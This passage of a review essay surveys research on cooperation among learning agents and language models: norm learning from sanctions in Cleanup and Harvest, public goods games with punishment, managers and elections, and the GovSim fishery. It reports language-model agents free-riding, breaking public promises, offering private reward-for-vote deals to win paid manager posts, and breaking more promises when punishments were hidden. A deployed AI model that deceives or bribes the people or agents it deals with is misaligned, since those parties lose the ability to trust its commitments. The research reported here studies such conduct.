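Later research has provided stronger evidence for the dilemma than for the remedy. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) found the same dilemma when people played Cleanup. Players did better when everyone cooperated than when nobody did, but a player whose four partners all cooperated did even better by defecting. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) describes Cleanup as a commonly used test.

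Inequity aversion did less well in a new trial. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), total reward in Harvest rose quickly for both inequity-averse agents and plain learners, then settled well below its peak. Agents with a preference that combined altruism and fairness learned more slowly but kept improving, and they finished near the others' peak. Equality was high under every method, but that does not show restraint either, because agents that exhaust a field together can all end up equally poor.

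Rewarding every agent for the group's total has a different drawback. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) tried this in a four-agent Cleanup in which two agents started near the orchard and two near the waste. One agent came to monopolise the apples while another mostly cleaned. The first agent free-rides on the second if we judge by who cleans and who eats, even though both were trained towards the same collective goal.

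*OpenSocialJax* (2026) tested current language models in groups of five on a game like Cleanup, and none fully resolved the dilemma. It measured how evenly the agents shared the cleaning by calculating an effective number of cleaners, which is 5 if all clean equally and 1 if a single agent does everything. If one agent does 60% of the work and the others 10% each, the number is 2.5. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept cleaning from trial to trial, but four other models, including GPT-6-Sol, cleaned less in later trials and earned less. After a successful trial, some agents wrote that they could rely on the others to clean.

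### Learning a norm from public sanctions

Guilt and envy of this kind work only if each agent can see what the others earn at every step. Vinitsky and colleagues consider that unrealistic for agents with different owners. Companies may want to keep their agents' reward functions secret or may have built them from private data, and people who share a road with automated cars cannot broadcast how satisfied they are. Sanctions are easier to make public, since anyone nearby can hear a driver sound the horn. The researchers therefore designed an agent, the Classifier Norm Model, that learns what its group disapproves of from a shared record of punishments. It works as follows:

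1. Whenever one agent has another in range of its beam, the system records what the first agent saw and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval and holding fire counts as approval. Every agent receives the full record.
2. Each agent uses the record to train its own classifier, a neural network that looks at a scene and estimates how likely the group is to punish the agent in it.
3. When an agent fires, it gets a small bonus if its classifier put the probability of punishment at 50% or more. Otherwise it pays a penalty, normally twice the size of the bonus. Holding fire brings neither.
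4. The agent learns by trial and error to maximise its points from the game plus these bonuses and penalties. It earns bonuses by punishing as the group does, and it protects its points by avoiding whatever the group punishes.

The agents start without any norm. If their early, more or less random firing hits agents of one kind slightly more often, the classifiers learn the pattern, the bonuses reward agents for repeating it, and the pattern grows stronger. Vinitsky and colleagues stopped training the classifiers after 50 or 100 million steps, depending on the game, while the agents' behaviour kept changing.

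Both games require agents to do some unrewarded work and to agree on which work to do. In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents share 384 berry sites and can replant any site in red, green or blue. Each site grows berries faster when more sites share its colour, so a field of one colour produces three times as many berries as an even mix. Half the agents get 2 points for eating a red berry and 1 for any other, while the other half get 2 for a green berry and 1 for any other. Replanting earns no points, so every agent has an incentive to eat instead of plant.

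The other game is a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution. Cleaning both kinds equally is no better than cleaning neither, so agents have to concentrate on the same one.

Agents in both games take on the colour of whatever they last planted or cleaned, and they tend to turn grey when they eat without working, so a grey agent is usually a free-rider. An agent hit by the beam freezes for 25 steps. If it is hit again within 50 steps, it loses 10 points and is removed for 25 more steps.

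The researchers compared groups of these agents with groups that used the same learning algorithm without the norm model, over 20 runs of the berry game and 10 of the cleaning game. The norm-learning groups earned more on average in both games, even after subtracting the points they lost to punishment and without counting the bonuses. In the berry game, the most common colour came to cover more than half of the field on average. The norm-learning groups made about as many hits as the other groups in the berry game and more in the cleaning game, so less punishment does not explain their higher earnings. They differed in which agents they punished, which gave agents more to lose by free-riding or by planting a rival colour.

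**Inferior norms.** Some groups settled on blue, which no agent prefers. If agents eat whatever grows, an all-blue field earns the group two thirds as many points as an all-red or all-green field, but more than twice as many as an even mix. An agent that starts replanting in red slows the growth of blue berries and risks punishment long before red berries are common enough to make up for it, so the group stays with blue, much as people keep using an old file format because others do. The norm model helps agents agree on a norm, but early accidents determine which norm they adopt.

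**Ablations.** In the cleaning game, the researchers also removed or changed parts of the design, with ten runs for each change:

- When the classifiers kept learning throughout, the group's return rose early and then fell quickly. The researchers suggest two possible reasons. Stray shots may have taught the classifiers to expect punishment of cooperative agents, or the classifiers may have forgotten how to treat offences that had become rare. Rare offences also undermined Axelrod's metanorms.
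- When agents learned only from sanctions they had observed themselves, they did better than the baseline but not as well as with the public record.
- When the bonus and penalty were equal, at 0.9 points each, the return fell slightly but stayed above the baseline.

Public records therefore help, though some of the benefit remains without them. Having to freeze the classifiers is a more serious limitation. A group that has stopped learning what to punish cannot easily change its norm when circumstances change, and someone outside the group has to choose when the learning stops.

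### Pointless rules as practice

Agents in the norm model have to learn at the same time what the group punishes and how to punish it. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, isolated the second task by fixing the rules in advance. Eight agents at a time, drawn from a population of 12, collected berries of 24 colours. Each berry was worth 4 points, but one colour was poisonous. A hundred steps after eating a poisonous berry, an agent began to get only 1 point per berry. It had usually eaten many other berries by then, so it had great difficulty working out which one had harmed it.

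The researchers trained separate populations under three conditions. The first had no rules. In the second, eating the poisonous berry was taboo, and the other agents saw any agent that ate it change colour. The third added a taboo on a harmless berry that worked in the same way. An agent that fired its beam lost 20 points and the agent it hit lost 35, but the shooter received 35 points if it hit a marked offender. Shooters therefore gained 15 points overall for correct punishment, so they had no incentive to leave punishing to others.

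Without rules, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. With one taboo, they first stopped shooting innocent agents, then became better at hitting offenders, and only then began to avoid the forbidden berry, since there was little reason to avoid it until punishment was reliable. With two taboos, agents broke the rules more often at first, but later they ate fewer forbidden berries in total and spent less time poisoned than agents with only one taboo.

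The pointless rule seems to help by giving agents more practice at shooting offenders. It may also keep them from shooting innocent agents, since some populations with one taboo relapsed into doing so, while those with two did not. The added benefit tended to be larger in bigger groups and when the poison was harder to identify, though it did not rise steadily with either.

The group lost 20 points overall for each correct punishment, as much as it loses when a poisoned agent eats about seven berries, and 55 for each mistaken one. Punishing someone for eating a harmless berry doesn't directly prevent poisoning, so it helps the group only through what agents learn from it. In the 2020 experiments, the second taboo raised the group's total reward only in the middle of training, roughly from the third to the fifth tenth. The published version, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance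 and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), also reports that the second taboo improved overall returns. The case for pointless rules is therefore strongest while agents are still learning to enforce, because once they enforce well, the group keeps losing points to a rule that has already served its purpose.

### Inferring rules without sanctions

An agent may also be able to learn a group's rules by watching what others do and avoid. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that assume everyone around them follows the same rules while pursuing their own interests. Each agent starts with a list of 68 possible rules, such as a ban on taking apples from someone else's territory or a duty for cleaners to clean the river when it is more than 30% polluted. It also has a model of how the game works,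 from which it calculates how likely an action would be with and without each rule. It then updates its belief in every rule separately:

new odds of the rule = old odds × (probability of the action if the rule holds / probability if it does not)

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 5% chance of a rule against taking apples from someone else's territory, and then repeatedly sees others walk past such apples. If walking past is twice as likely when the rule holds, nine such observations raise the probability above 95%. One theft that is eight times as likely without the rule cancels three of those observations.

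In the main experiment, a newcomer watched three experienced agents that followed five rules. After 300 steps it had identified 83% of the rules on average, whereas agents that learn from sanctions by trial and error need millions of steps. But only about a third of the rules it believed in were real. Sometimes it mistook a coincidence for a rule. For example, the river never became very dirty, so the newcomer never saw anyone move when it was very dirty, and concluded that moving was forbidden then. It was also unsure about the rule that farmers must pay cleaners in apples, because farmers often broke this rule when they had to catch up with the cleaner first. False beliefs are mostly harmless if they only make an agent too cautious, but an agent that punished others for breaking imaginary rules would do damage.

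Groups earned more and lost fewer apple fields when the experienced agents followed the five rules. Prohibitions survived when new agents gradually replaced old ones, even if each agent lived for only 50 steps. Duties often died out even with lifespans of 600 steps, because they applied to particular roles, so a new agent had few others to learn them from. Three learners that started with no rules still converged on shared ones, many of which served no purpose.

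These experiments had no free-riders to deter, because every agent received an internal penalty for breaking any rule it believed in. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan argue that motivation matters less for machines because designers can often build it in. However, a designer can do this only for their own agents. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan leave the role of sanctions open, noting that a sanction can both show that a rule exists and give agents a reason to follow it.

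*NormGym* (2026) tests whether an agent entering an established community can infer a hidden norm, while doing its own task, from both what others do and whom they publicly sanction. The norms concern who may go where, how and when to act, how to coordinate and how to divide things up. The designers made them specific to the simulated communities so that a language model is less likely to succeed by recalling customs from its training data.

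### Breaking a convention without knowing it

A newcomer can disrupt a group even if it has no reason to break the group's rules. In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) trained groups of ten agents to drive around a grid. An agent gained 1 point for reaching a destination and lost 5 for colliding with another agent. Across 20 training runs, some groups learned to keep left and others to keep right, and both conventions worked equally well. But when the researchers moved an agent into a group with the other convention, it scored much lower.

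The agent's training scores do not reveal this mismatch, because every partner it met in training drove on the same side. More training with the same partners would not reveal it either. Self-play, in which agents learn only from playing with one another, is therefore much riskier for conventions than for a game such as Go. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a strategy fully perfected through self-play is safe against any opponent, but when several conventions are possible, agents trained this way are safe only with others that share their convention.

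To remedy this, Lerer and Peysakhovich showed the agent a few examples of the group's behaviour during training. The agent maximised its game score plus a term that grew as it made the observed actions more probable. In the traffic game, 20 observations, two for each of the ten drivers, were enough to guide training towards the group's side of the road. Imitation alone did not produce a competent driver from so little data. The agent learned to drive by practising in simulation and needed the observations only to learn which convention to follow.

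The same method worked in a game where a speaker had to tell a listener which of three landmarks to go to, using any of 20 symbols. There are 6,840 ways to assign a different symbol to each landmark, so two agents trained separately are very unlikely to understand each other. It also helped in a hunting game where agents could gather plants safely for 1 point each or catch a stag together for 5 points each. Ordinary self-play never led to joint hunting. An agent that had observed a hunter often learned to hunt, and so did better than it would have with any partner from its own training.

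These experiments assume that the group already has a stable convention and that nobody gains by breaking it. They also leave out social expectations that a task's reward does not capture. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026), an agent that learned only from the task reward performed poorly in a game between a pedestrian and a vehicle. Another did much better when it was also rewarded for being predictable, aligning its values with the other player's and taking account of which player had the advantage. The researchers had to specify those extra rewards themselves, whereas Lerer and Peysakhovich's agents learned the missing information from examples.

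### What built-in punishment leaves untested

The agents in these simulations learned when to punish, but the researchers decided what punishment was, how much it hurt and what it cost.

| Simulation | What the target loses | What the punisher pays or gains | What helps an agent choose a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perolat and colleagues | 25 steps out of the game | Pays in time spent aiming | Its view of nearby agents and apples |
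| Hughes and colleagues | 50 points | Pays 1 point | Everyone's recent rewards |
| Köster and colleagues | 35 points | Pays 20 points, and gets 35 back if the target is marked | A mark on every offender |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | 25 steps frozen; after a second hit, 10 points and 25 steps out | Pays in time; gains a bonus for punishing as the group does | Colours that show recent work, and a public record of sanctions |

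These choices make deterrence much easier. With a fine of 50 points, a 2% chance of being fined cancels the gain from an apple worth 1 point. In the berry experiment, the marks identify offenders without error, so mistaken punishment comes only from bad aim or inexperience. On a shared server, agents would first have to work out from incomplete logs who had overused it, and they might have no way to impose a penalty.

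The simulations also show little about how agents would come to treat an action as a sanction. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) argues that sanctions work largely by telling onlookers what is acceptable, and that groups have conventions about who may sanction whom, when and why. The public record in the Classifier Norm Model captures part of this, since agents learn from punishments that others receive. But the record counts every shot as disapproval, even one fired to reach an apple, and it counts an agent as approving if it was too busy eating to fire. Any agent can punish any other in range, so groups cannot develop rules about who may punish whom.

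The agents also cannot lie, because the record is complete and accurate and no agent can forge a sanction, hide one or return under a new name. The test with private sanctions shows the effect of having less information, but not of having false information. Vinitsky and colleagues also gave every agent in the group the motive to punish. An operator who left it out would spare its agent the time and effort of punishing while the others kept order, and the results don't show how many such agents a group can include and still keep order.

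## Language models in contribution games

The agents that learned norms from public sanctions punished free-riders partly because their designers rewarded them for it. A language model can play a contribution game without being trained on it, so experimenters can observe whether it contributes, and whether it pays to make others contribute, when nobody has given it a motive to do either. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran such an experiment in early 2025.

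### A choice between two groups

Seven copies of a model played the public goods game for 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every agent joined one of two groups. Each agent had 20 tokens to keep or contribute to its group's pot, and contributions were multiplied by 1.6. In a second stage, each agent received 20 more tokens. Agents in the group without sanctions kept these. Agents in the group with sanctions saw what each member had contributed and could spend the extra tokens to reward or punish one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the other agent 1 token, and each token spent on a punishment took 3 away. The agents could not talk, and the researchers renumbered them every round, so no agent could later return a particular agent's favour or retaliate against it.

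Under these rules, deterring free-riding takes fewer tokens with punishment than with rewards. A lone free-rider among seven agents gains 15.4 tokens, and its six neighbours can take 18 from it by spending 1 token each. To deter it with rewards, the agents would have to give each contributor about 16 tokens more than a free-rider gets, every round. However, every token spent on punishment leaves the group 4 tokens poorer, while rewards only move tokens between agents.

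The researchers based their design on a 2006 experiment with people by the economists Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach, and the table includes that experiment's results for comparison. o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Free-riding means contributing 5 tokens or fewer.

| Player | Mean contribution, out of 20 | Free-riding decisions | Choices of the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
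|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | near 0% by the end | 93% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 70% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% | 43% | 0.22 |
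| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% | 0.60 |

Every reasoning model contributed less on average than every conventional one. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concluded from this that better reasoning does not lead to cooperation and may impair it.

The results for o3-mini complicate that conclusion. The researchers tested this one model at low, medium and high reasoning settings, and its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens to 11.1 and then 12.6. Free-riding fell from 7% of decisions to none, then jumped to 30%. At the low and medium settings, the agents mostly kept contributing about 10 tokens, whatever happened. At the high setting, two thirds of the decisions were to contribute 15 tokens or more and most of the rest were to free-ride, so very few were close to the average of 12.6. The researchers could afford only one run at the high setting and one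 of o1-preview, compared with five for each of the others.

High contributions did not always lead to high earnings. If nobody contributes or sanctions anyone, each agent ends a round with 40 tokens. The agents running o3-mini at high reasoning averaged 37, though their contributions should have brought them to 47.5. Since rewards cancel out within the group, punishment must have destroyed about 10.5 tokens per agent. GPT-4o agents earned the most, 48.1 tokens a round. They contributed 5 tokens fewer than the Llama agents, but the Llama agents lost more than 4 tokens a round to punishment.

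### Rewards, punishments and poor aim

People in the 2006 experiment punished about five times for every three rewards they gave. Llama agents punished about once for every 17 rewards, and GPT-4o agents almost never did. Punishing so rarely is not necessarily a weakness in a group where everyone contributes, but it leaves open how these agents would respond to a persistent free-rider. The Llama agents met only copies of themselves, none of which free-rode.

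Their generosity also seems to have had little to do with the incentives. In single runs with altered rules, Llama agents contributed about 94% of their tokens whether the multiplier was 1.2 or 2.5, and just as much when a punishment token removed 1 token instead of 3. The o1-mini agents contributed less at a multiplier of 2.5 than at 1.6, even though a higher multiplier returns more of each contributed token to the contributor. When the researchers described the game as a community project in which members invest, o1-mini's share of free-riding decisions fell from 69% to 46%.

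In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested twelve models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. In the public goods game, four agents played ten rounds, and each token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to every player. Eight of eleven models contributed about as much as people do in the first round, but by the end no model did.

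Some models also seem to use punishment badly. In the best-known experiment with people, by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, contributions held up when players could punish each other. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), which mainly measures how many steps ahead models reason about other players, the option to punish did not increase cooperation at any model size. One reason may be that the agents punished higher contributors. When people do this, it can be free-riders taking revenge on those who punished them. But where the pattern was strongest among the models, it appeared in the first round, before anyone had anything to avenge, and the wording of the sanction did not explain it. The study treats this as a secondary observation that needs replication.

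If agents punish contributors more often than free-riders, sanctions are worse than having none, because a larger fine makes free-riding more attractive.

### Whether reasoning causes free-riding

Newer models seem to continue the trend towards free-riding. Tewolde and colleagues had six models play four social dilemmas once each, in every possible match-up. Five of the six, all released after the models in the 2025 experiment, almost always defected: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash, which counts as two because it played with reasoning on and with reasoning off. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time overall but free-rode about 80% of the time in the public goods game.

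Gemini defected even with reasoning off, when it had to give its decision without any working. This counts against the simplest version of the claim that reasoning causes defection. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models on text produced by reasoning models. If so, reasoning could still be the cause, but through training rather than through what a model works out before a particular decision.

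The instructions offer another explanation. Tewolde and colleagues told every agent to maximise its own total points, and in a single prisoner's dilemma or public goods game the way to do that is to defect. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues stated no goal, so their agents had to decide for themselves what they were trying to achieve. The two experiments also differed in other ways that could matter:

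- The 2025 agents played 15 rounds and could sanction each other, while the 2026 agents made one decision with no consequences afterwards.
- The 2025 prompts used the name "public goods game", which a model may associate with what it has read about such experiments. Tewolde and colleagues left out the names of the games and labelled the actions with neutral codes.

Some models were tested in more than one study, which helps to separate these explanations. GPT-4o contributed 13.7 of 20 tokens when it had no stated goal, and never gave 5 or fewer. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, told it to maximise its own earnings over 20 rounds without sanctions or messages, and it gave 10 tokens in almost every round. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also gave 10 tokens under those instructions, but defected in the one-shot games. A selfish goal therefore does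 not make these models free-ride in a repeated game, and the one-shot format accounts for at least part of their defection. The comparison is less exact for GPT-4o because the studies used different versions of it.

The models' explanations of their choices suggest how reasoning could still matter. An o1-mini agent explained that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". A Llama agent that contributed everything also cited its own payoff as a reason, arguing that the project's earnings rise with contributions. That argument works only if other agents respond with rewards or by contributing more, since a contributed token returns just 0.23 to the agent that contributed it. If such explanations reflect what produced the decisions, some of the cooperation by older models rested on a loose calculation that a better reasoner would correct.

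Bin Tareaf found a similar difference in bargaining. In one version of the ultimatum game, a player who rejected an offer received 40 points, so rejecting any lower offer earned more. Only one of the twelve models set its minimum acceptable offer to match these payoffs, and it was the only one trained to reason. That model was small and completed only some of the tests. If the pattern is general, though, reasoning makes a model follow the payoffs more closely, which would lower contributions where free-riding earns more and raise them where contributing does.

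The most direct test of whether reasoning causes free-riding is to vary a model's reasoning and keep everything else the same. This gave mixed results for o3-mini. Both versions of Gemini 3 Flash already cooperated as little as possible in the one-shot games, but they also earned similar amounts when Tewolde and colleagues changed the rules to make cooperation worthwhile. These results do not support a general claim that reasoning causes free-riding. Newer models also behaved differently from one another in the cleaning game of *OpenSocialJax*.

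### Four ways to make cooperation pay

If models follow payoffs, a designer can try to change the payoffs instead of the models. Tewolde and colleagues compared four ways of doing so and used a prisoner's dilemma to illustrate each one. In these tables, the first number in each cell is the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
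| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other player does, defecting earns 1 point more, so two selfish players end up with 1 point each instead of 2.

**Repetition.** The same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round after each one, which makes five rounds on average. Suppose each player either always defects or uses grim trigger, cooperating until somebody defects and defecting from then on. Their expected totals are:

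| | Grim trigger | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | 10, 10 | 4, 7 |
| **Always defect** | 7, 4 | 5, 5 |

Defecting against a player who uses grim trigger earns 3 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for a total of 7, while cooperating earns 10. Defecting is still the better choice against a player who always defects.

Under **reputation**, players change partners every round but can see how a new partner has behaved. In the arrangement used for the proof, everyone starts in good standing. A player loses good standing by defecting against a partner who has it, and others then defect against that player. The next table gives the expected total for a player in good standing, assuming later partners are too.

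| Current partner | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **In good standing** | 2 now + 8 later = 10 | 3 now + 4 later = 7 |
| **In bad standing** | 0 now + 8 later = 8 | 1 now + 8 later = 9 |

Defecting against a partner in bad standing doesn't lower the punisher's payoff, so players have no reason to leave punishment to others. But players must know whether a partner's past defection was itself a punishment, which requires seeing how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.

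**Mediation.** Players may let a third party choose for them, under a rule everyone knows in advance. A suitable mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate to it, and defects for a player who delegates alone.

| | Cooperate | Defect | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Delegate** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Delegating never earns less than defecting, and it earns more if the other player delegates too. A player who tries to exploit someone who delegates faces defection.

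Players can sign a contract that sets payments between them based on what each one does. For example, the contract might let anyone who cooperates collect 2 points from the other player.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Defect** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

The payments cancel out if both cooperate. A lone defector gains 1 point from defecting but pays 2, so cooperating is now better whatever the other player does.

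The theorem behind the comparison covers any game with an equilibrium that is worse for every player than some other outcome. Under each of the four mechanisms, the better outcome can also be an equilibrium, supported by threats that the players would want to carry out if necessary. Repetition and reputation require a high enough chance of further rounds, and reputation also requires the full history.

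In all four proofs, players aim for the better outcome and return to the original equilibrium if anyone departs from the plan. The return needs no outside enforcement, because no player gains by deviating from that equilibrium alone. A contract adds payments that outweigh any gain from breaking it.

The theorem proves only that selfish players can cooperate. Universal defection, with everyone refusing to sign or delegate, is also an equilibrium, so only an experiment can show which outcome language models reach.

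### How much of the gain the models recovered

In the experiments, agents saw at most the last three rounds of history. For limited histories, the researchers proved a weaker result, in which players might not want to carry out their threats. Agents also had to design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposed one, all of them voted for the proposals they approved of, and the program chose at random among those with the most votes.

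Besides the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game, the agents played the traveller's dilemma and the trust game. In the traveller's dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 5 and earns more by naming a number one lower than the other player's. In the trust game, one player decides whether to entrust money to another, who can share the returns or keep them.

The table gives the share of the possible gain from cooperation that the agents achieved, where 0% is what they would earn if everyone defected and 100% is what they would earn if everyone cooperated. The figures for the two individual games are their average payoffs converted to this scale.

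| Mechanism | All four games | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game | All four games, after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 10% | 3% | 2% |
| Reputation, longer record | 23% | 36% | 10% | – |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 32% | 41% | 17% | – |
| Repetition | 59% | 77% | 33% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 83% | 47% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 84% | 88% | 100% |

Contracts did well in the public goods game, where the other mechanisms recovered less than half of the gain. With three players, an agent that stops contributing to punish a free-rider also hurts the third player, while a contract charges only the free-rider. Most models could also write a suitable contract. Under 94% of the contracts proposed for this game, a player did at least as well by contributing as by free-riding, whatever the others did. Mediation did worse because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed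 to delegate even when delegating was the better choice.

A contract can also divide the gains very unequally, so an agent can benefit from others' generosity without breaking any of its terms. In the public goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point each player gets if everyone free-rides, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78. Claude's result varied widely between runs, and Tewolde and colleagues describe the model as sometimes overly nice.

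Unlike repetition, contracts and mediation also relied on the program to observe every action without error, collect the payments and make sure that mediators kept to their rules. Agents with different owners would have to find somebody they all trusted to do this.

**Selection for higher-earning models.** The last column of the table shows what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned them the most. The calculation starts with equal numbers of all six models. Over 1,000 steps, a model's share grows if it earns more than average against the current population and shrinks if it earns less. The models do not change.

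Without a mechanism, GPT-4o earns the least because it still cooperates with partners that exploit it. It disappears from the population, and the share of the gain that the group recovers falls from 7% to 2%. Under repetition, mediation or contracts, cooperating with the right partners earns more than defecting. Models that often defect, or that fail to use a mediator or contract, become less common. The remaining models meet one another more often and cooperate nearly every time, so the group recovers almost the whole gain.

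This result covers only the six models in the experiment. A new model that could exploit the survivors might spread in the same way. The researchers could not do the calculation for reputation because agents changed partners throughout, so there was no separate payoff for each match-up.

Letting agents also see how their partner's earlier partners behaved reduced the recovered gain from 32% to 23%, although in theory reputation works best with this information. Most of the difference came from the trust game, where the recovered gain fell from 67% to 43%. It fell by 7 percentage points or less in each of the other games.

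The agents seem to have used records mainly as grounds for suspicion. They defected 80–100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. Apart from the Gemini models, agents often free-rode in the first round of the public goods game, so bad records accumulated early. Agents mentioned uncertainty about what others intended in 58% of their explanations in the reputation condition, and they did not cite returning a favour as a reason.

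Tewolde and colleagues conjecture that the models have trouble with long histories, but the supporting evidence is uneven. They varied the length of the history only in the prisoner's dilemma. With the fuller record, agents recovered 54% of the gain when they saw two past rounds, 36% with three and 41% with four. Agents also tended to cooperate more when another round was less likely, although they then had less to gain from a good reputation. One would not expect either pattern from players who calculate the value of their reputation.

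### Managers, pay and elections

A group can also give one member the power to punish, as the communities Ostrom studied did when they appointed monitors. Seyedin and colleagues tested this with five agents, 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. A manager saw every contribution and could spend up to 10 tokens a round on punishment and up to 10 on rewards. Each token spent took 3 from an agent or gave it 3. In some versions, the agents elected a manager every five rounds. The researchers ran each version two to five times and reported only averages.

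In a group of this size, an agent that keeps all its tokens gains 13.6. The manager would have to spend 5 tokens to cancel that gain, so its budget covers two free-riders per round. The manager spends these tokens from its own earnings, while everyone benefits if the free-riders start contributing.

Before adding a manager, Seyedin and colleagues tested groups of agents that all ran the same model, with and without messages. They ran the version without messages in two experiments. The table shows how often agents cooperated, which the researchers define as contributing any amount.

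| Model | No messages, first experiment | No messages, second experiment | Public and private messages | Mean contribution with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 19.9 |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 99.5% | 100% | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64% | 97% | 100% | 15.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 55.5% | 93% | 18.5 |
| Grok 3 | 16% | 4.5% | 95% | 19.0 |
| Qwen Plus | 0% | 0% | 62% | 5.7 |

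The two versions without messages had the same rules, yet Gemini's and DeepSeek's results each differed by 30 to 40 percentage points between them, so smaller differences elsewhere in the study could easily be due to chance.

Seyedin and colleagues report that Grok contributed in 16% of cases when groups had neither messages nor a manager, 95% when they could exchange messages, and 100% when they also had a manager who could punish. The manager can therefore account for only 5 points of the rise from 16% to 100%. Qwen contributed in 62% of cases with messages alone and in 56–76% with messages and a manager, depending on how the group chose the manager.

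Mixed-model groups of five provide better evidence that managers help, because their agents could exchange messages both with and without a manager. With an elected manager, agents contributed in 99–100% of cases. Without one, the rate fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in the five combinations that included Qwen, and by half a point in the one that did not. When a group included both Qwen and Grok, those two models' contributions fell towards zero by the last round. A single Qwen agent among four Claude agents kept contributing without a manager. Example and persuasion may therefore not be enough to keep two free-riders in a group of five contributing, though each of these results comes from only two runs.

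Public messages were more effective than private ones at getting agents to contribute. In groups of Gemini agents, 99.5% of decisions were to contribute something when messages were public, but only 31.5% when they were private. Qwen still broke a third of its public promises, where a promise counted as broken if the contribution missed the stated amount by more than 5 tokens or more than a quarter.

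A salary of 5 tokens a round would cover the manager's cost of punishing one free-rider, but it also made the job worth competing for. Without a salary, only Claude and Qwen offered other agents private deals, such as rewards in return for votes. When the manager was paid, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok also offered them, and only GPT-4o never did. The agents kept 18% of the deals that the researchers could follow to the end. Some offers promised rewards for agents that contributed, so they may have supported cooperation as well as the candidate's chances of election.

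**Hiding punishments.** Claude, GPT-4o and Grok broke no promises when everyone could see whom the manager had punished and why. They broke 2–4% of their promises when punished agents learned only that they had lost tokens. Qwen broke about 21% of its promises in both conditions. The increases for the first three models are only suggestive because there were so few runs.

**Elections.** Voters almost never replaced a manager. The sitting manager won all 27 elections in single-model groups and 44 of 48 in mixed groups, usually because the opposing votes were split among several candidates. Seyedin and colleagues take this as a sign that elections fail to hold managers to account. The single-model groups are a poor test of this because voters could only replace a manager with another copy of the same model. In the mixed groups, all four changes were between Claude and Grok, whose single-model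 groups had earned the most or close to it under their own managers. Voters who kept either model may have had little to gain from a change.

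## Language models sharing a resource that can run out

Every round of a public goods game starts with fresh tokens, so free-riding in one round does no lasting damage. In a fishery, however, what an agent takes this month reduces what everyone can take later. To see how language models manage a resource like this, Piatti and colleagues built the Governance of the Commons Simulation, or GovSim. It uses the lake from the first section, and many later experiments have copied or adapted it.

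### How GovSim works

Five copies of one model fish the lake for up to twelve months. Each month has four steps:

1. Each agent privately decides how many tons to catch, and the program carries out all five decisions at once.
2. The program tells everyone what each agent caught.
3. The agents discuss whatever they like in ordinary language.
4. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses and the run ends.

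The instructions explain these rules without encouraging agents to be cooperative or greedy. Two other versions use the same arithmetic, one with shepherds who share a pasture and the other with factory owners who share a river they pollute.

Piatti and colleagues measure survival as the number of months before the stock collapses and as the share of runs that last all twelve months. Gain is the average total catch per agent, which is 120 tons if all five agents fish at the sustainable limit throughout. Equality is the same index as in Harvest, applied to the agents' catches. Overuse is the share of individual catches above the sustainable amount. (The published formula compares each catch with the whole group's limit, but in a later reproduction, agents that each took 20 tons scored 100%, which makes sense only if the limit is per agent.) Agents that barely fish score perfectly on survival,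 so no single measure is enough.

### The first results and a reproduction

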